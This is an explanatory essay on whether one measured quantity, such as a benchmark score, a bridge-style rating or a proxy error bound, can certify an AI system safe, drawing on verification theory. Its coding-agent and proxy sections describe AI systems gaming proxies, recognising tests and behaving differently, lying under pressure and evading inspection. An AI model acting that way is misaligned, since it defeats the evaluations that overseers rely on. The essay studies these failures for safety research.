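# Can any single measurable quantity certify an AI system safe as capabilities grow?

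## What would it mean for one number to certify an AI system?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it acts in ways nobody wanted. Much of it comes down to deciding whether to release a particular system. Many proposals would base that decision on one number. Someone measures or computes a quantity, compares it with a threshold, and approves the system if the quantity is on the right side. The quantity and its threshold form a *certificate* if a stated safety claim follows from the comparison under stated assumptions. Engineers have such certificates for bridges and aircraft. People disagree about the partly mathematical question of whether AI can have one, and whether it would still hold as systems become more capable.

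A single number is appealing partly because AI companies' current safety thresholds are often vague and inconsistent. Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model can cross the first without crossing the second. Companies also often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

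A shared number would fix much of this. Anyone could compare two companies' results, a legislature could write the limit into a statute, and an auditor could redo the measurement. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose expected yearly harm as the common unit: the number of attacks in a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. The unit is sensible, but its values are hard to estimate. They chose most of the cyber values themselves, for illustration, and found too little evidence to set any for biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility of bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says such methods are not yet common or practical for frontier systems, the most capable at a given time.

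### Measurement, threshold, claim, assumptions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation has set its risk threshold for a new system at 0.25. Testing and field data give the system a risk score of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable to deploy. This reasoning has four parts: a measurement (0.18), a threshold (0.25), a safety claim (the system is acceptable to deploy), and the assumptions that connect the two figures to the claim. Those assumptions include, for example, that the score rises and falls with actual harm and that future use will resemble the tests. The example does not state them, although the paper does warn that statistical reasoning of this sort is sensitive to biased data and to the design of the metric.

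In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set a numerical test for the risk of losing control of a model (xAI, 2025). It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 0.5 on a benchmark called MASK. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the benchmark's 1,000 questions measure whether a model faithfully reports its beliefs under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate served as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, in this case the risk of losing control. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* gives the rates for its two versions as 0.49 and 0.46, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. The *margin*, the distance between a measured value and the threshold at which the safety claim fails, was therefore 0.01 for the worse version.

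The measurement may well have been accurate, but a limit of one half allows a model that lies in 49 cases out of 100. A critical LessWrong forum post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, also objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a system's aims differ disastrously from those its makers intended. If the critic is right, even a score of zero would not have supported the claim. "Almost nothing" is probably too strong, since people can hardly supervise a model that lies to them. Still, xAI itself said only that deception may increase the risk, which does not justify any particular threshold. xAI (2025) kept the limit in its December 2025 framework. The version in force since 30 June 2026 has no such limit, and xAI (2026) now bases the final decision on an overall judgement of the evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise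 treats test scores as proxies that inform a judgement but do not settle it.

No measurement can determine where a threshold belongs. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems by a bound on their failure rate, and they therefore divide the process into two steps. A public authority first sets the failure probability it will accept and the range of inputs the bound covers. Engineers then test whether the system meets the bound. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, where society tolerates some accidents in return for mobility.

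A certificate's assumptions are easy to overlook. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) presents a safety argument for an AI predictor with a guardrail that releases a prediction only if it adds no more than a fixed amount to the estimated risk. Many predictions could each stay within that limit and still add up to a large effect, so the argument also needs a condition on the whole run of predictions, which the paper lists as a separate assumption. Stating assumptions openly is much of what distinguishes a certificate from a benchmark score. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that developers can overfit or game a fixed test set, whereas a certificate comes with a clear statement of the conditions under which it can fail.

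### A bridge and its load

Highway bridges offer a case in which one number does nearly everything people hope for. The United States set up national inspection standards after the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people, and under those standards engineers must rate every public highway bridge longer than twenty feet. The result is a *rating factor*, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* (2015) defines as the multiple of a given traffic load that the bridge can carry:

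$$RF = \frac{C - \gamma_{DC}\,DC - \gamma_{DW}\,DW}{\gamma_{L}\,(LL + IM)}$$

Here $C$ is the capacity of the part being rated, $DC$ the effect of the structure's own weight, $DW$ that of the road surface and utilities, $LL$ the effect of the vehicles, and $IM$ an allowance for their movement. Each factor $\gamma$ adjusts a load for uncertainty. Suppose a girder can bear 1,000 units of bending, the bridge's own weight takes up 400, and the rated truck adds another 400, all factors included. The rating factor is then 600/400, or 1.5. The threshold is 1.0, so the margin is 0.5, which means the truck could weigh 50% more and still meet the threshold.

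A bridge's load rating deserves its authority for several reasons. Engineers know the physics well enough to compute what a steel girder will bear from the plans and the latest inspection. They calculate the rating for a set of standard trucks at legal weights, and anything heavier needs a permit and a separate rating. The bridge also doesn't get stronger when inspectors test it. Its condition and traffic mostly change slowly, inspectors return about every two years, and engineers can rate it again when either has changed.

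Even so, engineers had to find out which number to trust. The handbook describes a study of 74 bridges in which researchers estimated each bridge's reliability from a million random simulations and compared it with the bridge's rating factor, computed by an older and a newer method. The newer method's ratings tracked reliability closely, while the older method's hardly tracked it at all. Both methods produce a figure called a rating factor, and nobody could tell from the figure alone which method had produced it. To learn which method to trust, they needed an independent estimate of how often each bridge would fail, and no one has such an estimate for most AI systems.

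A rating also covers only the parts and loads included in it. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007 because a design error had left some of its gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the members of a truss, too weak for their load. The Federal Highway Administration then issued guidelines for rating the plates as well. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore fell in March 2024 when a container ship struck a pier, which a truck rating does not account for. A separate calculation for ship collisions had existed since 1991, but the bridge's owner had not done it. The NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the bridge's risk was almost 30 times the acceptable level.

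### Never, rarely, or less than another

Safety claims differ in strength, and much confusion comes from evidence for a weak claim that readers take as evidence for a strong one.

The strongest claim is that a given harm never happens. Mathematicians can sometimes prove this, but only for the property and inputs covered by the proof. Levy and Perl cite work that formally verified exact safety properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance with about 300 neurons. They put the method's practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far below the size of a modern language model.

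A weaker claim is that the harm happens with at most a stated probability. Aviation uses this kind of claim. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns against applying this figure to AI, where researchers lack both long records of past failures and a settled list of the ways a system can fail. He also points out that most AI research would count a 99.9% success rate as excellent, even though the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

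An even weaker claim is that a system is safer than another, or at least no worse. This is often the easiest claim to support, since a tester can run both systems on the same tasks without specifying how much harm is tolerable. But it doesn't establish a maximum level of harm unless someone already knows how dangerous the other system is. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and noted that this could weaken standards across companies.

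### A coding agent as a test case

AI systems lack most of what makes the bridge rating work, and three terms help explain why. A system's *capability* is what it can do when people try to get it to, which may be much more than it usually does. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because better tools and prompting may draw out more later. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or conditions during measurement and those the system later encounters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that learns its methods in an office and then uses them on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly people train or select systems to score well on a measure. If the same robot's reward depends on finding no mess, it might switch off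 its own vision. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once it becomes a target.

Consider now a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, changing files and running commands. A company gives the agent 1,000 test tasks, reviews the changes it makes, and approves it for work on live software if at least 99.9% of the tasks contain no harmful change. The measurement is the share of clean tasks, and the threshold allows one harmful task. An agent with a perfect record passes with a margin of one task, and an agent with one harmful task passes with none. The natural safety claim is of the middle strength, that in real work the agent does harm in at most one task in a thousand. The rule could mislead in many ways:

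- An agent whose true rate of harm is well above one in a thousand can pass by luck.
- Reviewers can miss harmful changes, above all subtle ones.
- The company's definition of harm can omit something that matters, such as a leaked password.
- The count treats a broken web page and a deleted customer database alike.
- Real tasks can differ from the test tasks.
- The agent can recognise the test and behave differently in it, as some models already can according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.
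- The company can train the agent on the test, or try many versions and keep the one that passes.
- Changes that are harmless one by one can do harm together.
- Over a million tasks, a true rate of one in a thousand still means a thousand harmful ones.
- The company can update the agent after approval, or give it wider access.
- A more capable successor can do far more damage in the one task that goes wrong.

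A number that escaped all of these would have to meet several conditions at once, including covering every harm that matters and remaining valid as capabilities grow. The candidates come from different fields. Control engineers can prove that a system never leaves a safe region by using Lyapunov and barrier functions, which assign a value to each of the system's states. Statisticians offer calibrated confidence thresholds, below which a system must abstain or ask for help, and upper bounds on measured failure rates, the family that includes the coding agent's test. Researchers in scalable oversight, which studies how weaker overseers can supervise more capable systems, have looked for a safe ratio of oversight to capability. Lawmakers have set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, and companies have set them for capability scores and for safety benchmarks such as MASK.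 The remaining candidates limit optimization by capping how hard anyone may push a system to score well on a measure.

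## What must a quantity satisfy to be sufficient for safety?

A condition is necessary for safety if every safe system meets it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is safe. Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer database during its 1,000 test tasks. It has failed a necessary condition, so the company can reject it. An agent that deletes nothing has met that condition but may still be unsafe. An agent with no permission to change files cannot damage them, so lacking permission is sufficient for that narrow claim. It isn't necessary, because careful agents change files without harm all the time. A certificate has to be sufficient, but if it is far from necessary, many safe systems will fail it and companies will look for reasons to ignore it.

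A single number can be both necessary and sufficient for a precisely stated kind of safety. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, and designers often have to train on an approximate reward function because they can't write down the one they want. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between two reward functions. It proves that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, measured by the true function, when someone improves a system using the approximate one, and that a large distance makes a large loss possible. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies, or ways of behaving, in the same order. However, computing it requires the true reward function or something just as good, which the designers lack.

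A number sufficient for safety in general is easy to define. Let $S(x) = 1$ if system $x$ is safe and $S(x) = 0$ otherwise, and set the threshold at 1. This single quantity is necessary and sufficient, but it is useless because anyone who could compute it would already know whether the system is safe. (For some properties of programs, no algorithm can compute the corresponding $S$ in every case.) A sufficient number therefore exists, and the dispute is about whether people can measure one or find a measurable stand-in whose link to $S$ they have good reason to trust.

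### Six conditions

A stand-in can fail in several ways, and they are easiest to tell apart in quantities that fail in only one.

*Coverage* requires the safety claim to include every harm that matters. For example, a coding agent on a machine with no network hardware has zero network connections available. An inspector can check that number, and no input, training or upgrade to the model changes it. It fully supports the claim that the agent will not send customer data over the internet, but the agent can still delete the data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests proving that containment measures meet precise specifications, but such a proof would also cover only what the specifications mention. Broad benchmarks have gaps too. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from MLCommons, leaves out social bias. Its scoring for individual hazards also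 assumes that an unsafe answer belongs to the same category as the question, but a question about defamation can draw an answer that helps with a crime without defaming anyone.

*Soundness* requires the claim to be true whenever the quantity passes its threshold. An automatic reviewer might miss one harmful change in five, whatever the task or version of the agent. An agent could then make harmful changes and still pass with none found. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes a forerunner of AILuminate, reports a check for such misses. Human annotators looked at 660 responses that the automatic evaluator had not flagged as unsafe, and judged 88 of them unsafe. If testers know the miss rate and it is stable, they can weaken the claim or tighten the threshold to allow for it, so an unknown rate does more damage.

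The indicator $S$ fails only *measurability*, the requirement that someone can obtain the quantity before deployment, with feasible effort and known error. The reward distance has much the same problem. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an earlier distance of this type, notes that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Even when the true reward is known, the error can be large. Skalse and colleagues estimated their distance by sampling in a simulated control task and got 0.90 for two reward functions whose real distance was zero, against 1.71 for two exact opposites. The estimates still ranked the pairs correctly, but any threshold that required a distance near zero would have rejected a perfect match.

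*Uniformity* requires the link between the quantity and safety to hold for all inputs and behaviours the system can reach, not only those tested. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach states A, B and C. Its user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. A is available throughout testing, so the agent always goes there and scores perfectly. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the same agent goes to C, the state the user likes least, even though nobody gamed the test. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because it has effectively unlimited possible inputs. That seems right for claims about all inputs, though a finite sample can still support a claim about inputs from a fixed population.

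A quantity lacks *resistance to optimization* if it reliably indicates safety in every situation a given system encounters but stops doing so once people build new systems to score well on it. Suppose refusing dangerous requests is a reliable sign of caution when developers train models to be cautious in general. A developer could instead train a model to refuse every question on a benchmark's topics, which would raise its score without making it more cautious on other topics. MLCommons forbids this kind of tuning for AILuminate and can permanently ban a system for violations. The rule is sensible, but how far the score can be trusted then depends on how well the rule is enforced.

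*Persistence* requires that the link, or a known rule for updating the threshold, survive growth in capability and changes to the system. Evidence of inability can fail this requirement. If experts try hard and cannot get an agent to find a single software vulnerability, the agent is unlikely to break into anything by that route, but its successor may find vulnerabilities easily. Under AILuminate's rules, a tested system counts as untested if it is given a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request). Publishers must also declare results from retired versions of the benchmark "obsolete".

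The conditions of uniformity and resistance to optimization overlap, because a link that held for every behaviour of every system that training could produce would satisfy both. They should still be assessed separately, because testers can find failures of uniformity by sampling more widely, but to find failures of resistance someone has to try to raise the score.

### Combining margins

A quantity can satisfy all six conditions and still combine many measurements. Suppose an evaluator computes a margin $m_i$ for each of $n$ requirements, with zero at the threshold. The combined margin is

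$$m = \min(m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n),$$

and $m \geq 0$ exactly when the system meets every requirement. Being single is therefore not the obstacle, provided someone has a sound margin for each harm.

An average can hide a complete failure on one criterion. If a system is scored from 0 to 1 on 100 criteria and gets 1 on 99 of them and 0 on the other, its average is 0.99 and its minimum is 0. A second system that scores 0.98 on every criterion has a lower average, even though it is much better on the criterion the first system failed. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average. It concludes that a composite score can be used to rank systems that have already qualified, but cannot by itself certify that a system meets a safety constraint.

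This conclusion is a little too strong. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the average is at least $\tau$, the score on that criterion is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\tau}{w_j},$$

because the other criteria can contribute at most $1 - w_j$. With 100 equal weights, an average of 0.999 does guarantee at least 0.9 on every criterion. But the same rule would reject a system that scored 0.998 on all of them. An average becomes sufficient only at thresholds so strict that it is nowhere near necessary.

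In practice, people sometimes take minimum scores and then average them, which can hide the worst result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software for scoring models under the EU's code of practice on AI. In its worst-case setting, the software takes the lowest score for each test item across several conditions, then averages those scores over a group of items. The average reflects the worst condition for each item, but a model that completely failed one item in 100 could still receive 99% of full marks.

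A pass-or-fail verdict based on the smallest safety margin needs agreement only on each threshold, but saying how much room remains, or which requirement is weakest, needs a common scale. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes to certify healthcare robots by the smallest margin among their critical capabilities. For a robot that helps patients from bed to wheelchair, it suggests limits of 50 newtons on unexpected force and 200 milliseconds on response time. Suppose a robot stays 10 newtons inside the force limit and 30 milliseconds inside the time limit. The force margin is the smaller number in these units, but if time is measured in seconds, the time margin becomes 0.03 and is the smaller. The robot passes either way, because changing units cannot make a positive margin negative.

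Dividing each margin by its limit gives 20% for force and 15% for time, but equal percentages need not mean equal danger. Eide and Holt refuse to subtract when raters grade abilities on a four-point scale, because the grades have an order but no fixed distance between them. Similarly, a rate of 5% unsafe responses on the v0.5 benchmark does not by itself indicate low or high risk, and the acceptable rate probably differs between hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap between AI capability and human control as a difference, but point out that neither term has an agreed measure. Anterola and colleagues favour expected yearly harm, which would give all these margins one unit if anyone could estimate it well enough.

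When small contributions add up to a single harm, the quantity to bound is their sum, and taking the smallest margin is wrong. For example, the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* checks predictions one at a time. If each prediction could raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, 1,000 of them could raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

Uncertainty also accumulates. If each of 100 margins holds with 95% confidence, the minimum holds with less than 95% confidence. The simplest way to restore 95% for the minimum is to require 99.95% for each margin. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) adds that a standard way of estimating error fails when two components tie for lowest, and a developer who keeps repairing the weakest criterion may well produce such a tie. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a proof and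 a test score, raises further problems.

### The 2-epsilon bound

Under one strong assumption, choosing whichever policy scores best on a proxy is nearly as good as choosing the best policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value by the proxy. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \leq \varepsilon.$$

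Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true value and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest proxy value. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)] \leq 2\varepsilon.$$

The proxy's errors on $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ each add at most $\varepsilon$. The middle difference is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy value than $\hat\pi$. The resulting bound of $2\varepsilon$ cannot be improved. If two policies have true values of 10 and 8 and both have a proxy value of 9, then $\varepsilon$ is 1, and choosing by proxy may select the worse policy and lose 2.

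The proof holds for any number of policies and any amount of search among them, so the proxy has both uniformity and resistance to optimization within the available set. The proof does not establish persistence, because a more capable system has new policies available and someone must check the assumption again for those. The bound also only compares the chosen policy with the best available one, so it does not ensure safety if every available policy is dangerous. The same assumption does give an absolute bound, $J(\hat\pi) \geq \hat J(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon$. If safety requires a true value of at least $T$, a proxy value of at least $T + \varepsilon$ is therefore a certificate.

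Gleave and colleagues prove a related bound that starts from an average error. Let $D$ be the average difference between two reward functions over a sample of the steps an agent might take. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2K}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The factor $K$ must be large enough that $K$ times the sampling probability of every step is at least the probability that the two optimal policies take it. The cost can be enormous. Consider a toy environment with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the size that Skalse and colleagues used in their experiments. With even sampling, $K$ could be as high as 4,096, and the bound would then be 163,840 times the average error. If the policies take a step that the sample leaves out altogether, no finite $K$ exists and the bound disappears.

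### Policies nobody tested

Measuring a proxy's error only on tested policies does not bound the loss from relying on it. Suppose an evaluator tests ten policies and finds the proxy exactly right on each, with values between 0 and 50. An eleventh, untested policy has a proxy value of 100 and a true value of minus one million. Anyone who picks the policy with the highest proxy value will choose the eleventh. Testing that policy too would leave the same problem with a twelfth, and searching for high scores tends to find the errors that testers missed.

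Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a uniform error bound fails in many realistic cases. In one experiment, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic in a simulator. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks the goal well when the cars drive roughly like people. Cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 for human-like driving to −57.38.

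A correlation on tested behaviour can still support a guarantee if the new policy stays close to the tested one. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the tested policy, and $G$ the new policy's gain by the proxy, in standard deviations. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that the true gain is at least

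$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their time over situations and actions. Take $r = 0.8$ and $G = 1$. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.5. If it is 5, the same proxy gain is compatible with a true loss of 0.4. The theorem excludes any policy that does something the tested policy never does, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

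When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised this kind of divergence during training in the traffic simulator, the true reward rose to −1.15, well above that of human-like driving and not far below the −0.93 they got by training on the true reward itself. The method is less promising as a certificate for much more capable systems, because their value lies partly in doing things that no tested system did.

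### Averages that hide a catastrophe

Even a bound that holds for every policy may permit a disaster if $J$ is an average. Suppose $J$ is the average damage per task in dollars and $\varepsilon$ is 5, so that the policy chosen by the proxy does at most 10 dollars more damage per task, on average, than the best policy. If the best policy does no damage, the bound permits a policy that does 10 dollars of damage on every task. It also permits one that does 10 billion dollars of damage on one task in a billion and none on the rest.

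An evaluator can instead look at the worst situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a goal which matches the intended one in most of training but departs from it later. It proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best possible average in training, but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy in a given situation. If the two goals differ in only a thousandth of training situations, failing completely in those situations lowers the average by at most a thousandth of its range, while the worst-case regret includes the full shortfall.

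Worst-case regret is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the worst situation the system could face. It is also still relative to the best available policy, so regret is zero in a situation where every available policy ends in disaster.

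## Can an algorithm decide whether an AI system is safe?

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out an algorithm that computes the indicator $S$ for every program, which would have made any other certificate unnecessary. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. To decide this, an algorithm must always finish and return the correct yes or no. The theorem applies to "never deletes a customer database", because some programs delete databases and others don't. It doesn't apply to the length of a program's code, which anyone can measure, because length isn't part of what the program does.

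### From halting to harm

Rice's theorem follows from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "loops forever". Either result would be wrong, so the algorithm cannot exist.

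*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this to harm. For any program $T$ and input $I$, one can write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I in isolation and then, if that run finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ stops on $I$, so a checker that could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any other property of behaviour if the harmful act is replaced with behaviour that differs in that property from a program that runs forever and does nothing.

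The troublesome programs can be short and simple. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper was written. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any ordinary test, but certifying it safe would amount to proving the conjecture.

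Certification has to confirm compliance, but running a program can only reveal violations of a rule of the form "never do this". An evaluator who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the harm, but no length of safe operation rules out harm at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that other kinds of evidence can't fully solve this problem, because some safe programs have no evidence of safety that a machine could check in finite time. For rules such as "every request eventually gets an answer", some violations also lack checkable evidence.

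The halting problem means that no single method can predict the behavior of every program. Some programs can still be predicted, as Alfonseca and colleagues themselves point out. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

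### Unbounded inputs and finite machines

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most ambitious use of these theorems. Its static half, which covers systems that do not change, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Soundness has the same meaning as before. A verifier is *complete* if every safe system passes, so passing is necessary for safety and, if the verifier is also sound, sufficient. It is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

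When a system can receive unlimited inputs, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete. Mathematical proofs of safety are also limited. By Gödel's theorem of 1931, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. It follows from the halting problem that no sound system of this kind can prove the safety of every safe program. If one could, an algorithm could search through its proofs while running the program, and would eventually find either a proof of safety or the harm. It would then decide whether any given program is safe, which no algorithm can do.

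Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to answer the objection that real computers have finite memory. The theorem is that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences describe objects and their relations using phrases such as "for all" and "there exists". The proof represents a machine's run as a grid, with moments in time along one side and memory positions along the other, and constructs a sentence that describes a run ending in a halt. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. A complete list would therefore identify every machine that runs forever.

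Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but adds that the search can require an impractical amount of computation. For sufficiently rich specifications, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no tractable solution in general. The paper also rules out any method faster than exponential time, but this does not follow from its stated assumption, which excludes only tractable methods. Many running times lie between tractable and exponential.

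The theorems establish that no verifier for all programs can have all three properties, but they imply much less for a regulator approving a single system. A certificate for a particular agent on particular hardware does not have to hold in every finite structure. Even a claim about every finite structure can have a proof, such as the claim that every nonempty finite ordered list has a last entry. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method for finding all such truths. Gumbau Mezquita needs the whole class because a system that rewrites itself might become any member of it, but that is a separate problem from checking the system as it stands.

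### Machines that always stop

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI system, but argues that designers don't have to build arbitrary ones. They can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

Melo and colleagues care most about halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. Suppose also that its input always has $L$ bits and that someone has written a *judge function*, a program that marks each output as acceptable or not. A tester could then run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output, so it is decidable whether every output is acceptable. Agarwal (2026) similarly finds in *No Certificate for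 Alignment* that checking an alignment property over all inputs is undecidable for architectures that can run any program, but only NP-hard for simple feedforward networks, which means no known method is fast in every case.

A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows $2^{800}$ inputs, or more than $10^{240}$. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to apply the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a default output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that the combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network does, and nobody has to understand the network. The guarantee is only as good as the judge function, and Melo and colleagues name writing that function as the main practical difficulty.

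Safety is harder to decide for an agent that calls a language model in a loop. The whole process may never stop even though each call does, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss the combined effect of several. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They note that halting makes the question of alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

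Gumbau Mezquita replies that halting makes a single finite system decidable but not the class of all finite systems, and that even the single system may take too much computation to check. The first objection matters little, because Melo and colleagues want designers to build particular systems and never promise a verifier for all of them. The second does count against checking every input in advance, but it is much weaker against filtering, where the judge has to examine only the outputs that the system actually produces.

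Pérez-Acle analyzes how long it takes to check programs that have a time limit. If programs may run for at most $T$ steps, an evaluator can check whether one does something forbidden by running it for $T$ steps in a sealed environment. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the verdict is "safe", the program performs the forbidden action, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing, so any verdict that arrives well before the time limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on such programs, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the checker that simulated the full run was always right. A machine with $m$ bits of memory can pass through $2^m$ different states, so for real computers the full run may be far too long to simulate.

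### How rare are safe policies?

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safety becomes impossible to verify as systems become more expressive, meaning able to compute more complicated functions. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is *coNP-complete* for a system flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of $m$ input bits. This means that a harmful input, once found, can quickly be used to show that the system is unsafe, but no known method can always establish quickly that no harmful input exists.

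The proof takes a logical formula in $m$ true-or-false variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs, and recognising such formulas is a standard coNP-complete problem.

Yao extends the result to systems that may sometimes fail, but only for tolerated failure rates below $2^{-m}$. A formula that is ever false is false for at least one of the $2^m$ inputs, so the proof needs a tolerance small enough to exclude a single failure. Yao's claim that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system is backwards, because $2^{-m}$ shrinks as $m$ grows. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, and a computer can check all $2^{29}$ inputs, about 540 million, one by one. For more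 complex systems, the proof does not apply at that tolerance.

The paper also assumes that a safe system must avoid catastrophe on every possible input. Yao argues that capable systems search for edge cases, so failures that would be rare by chance may not stay rare. This is a good reason to hold the system to a strict standard, but the coNP-completeness result is about the verifier, which has to succeed on every policy, including those built from the hardest formulas. A developer who wants a certificate can avoid building such a policy. An AI system trying to evade inspection might produce one, but the verifier could then decline to approve it.

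Yao's other main claim is that safe policies are a vanishing fraction of all policies. There are $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ input bits. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536 for $m = 4$ and about 1 in $10^{308}$ for $m = 10$. These fractions depend on the assumption that only one function is safe. If only one of the 16 inputs for $m = 4$ is dangerous and either answer is acceptable on the other 15, half of all the functions are safe. If $k$ inputs are dangerous, the fraction is $2^{-k}$, however many harmless inputs there are.

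Rarity would not show that safe policies are hard to find, either, because training and design don't pick functions at random. Exactly one of those functions correctly identifies even numbers, and a programmer can write it in one line.

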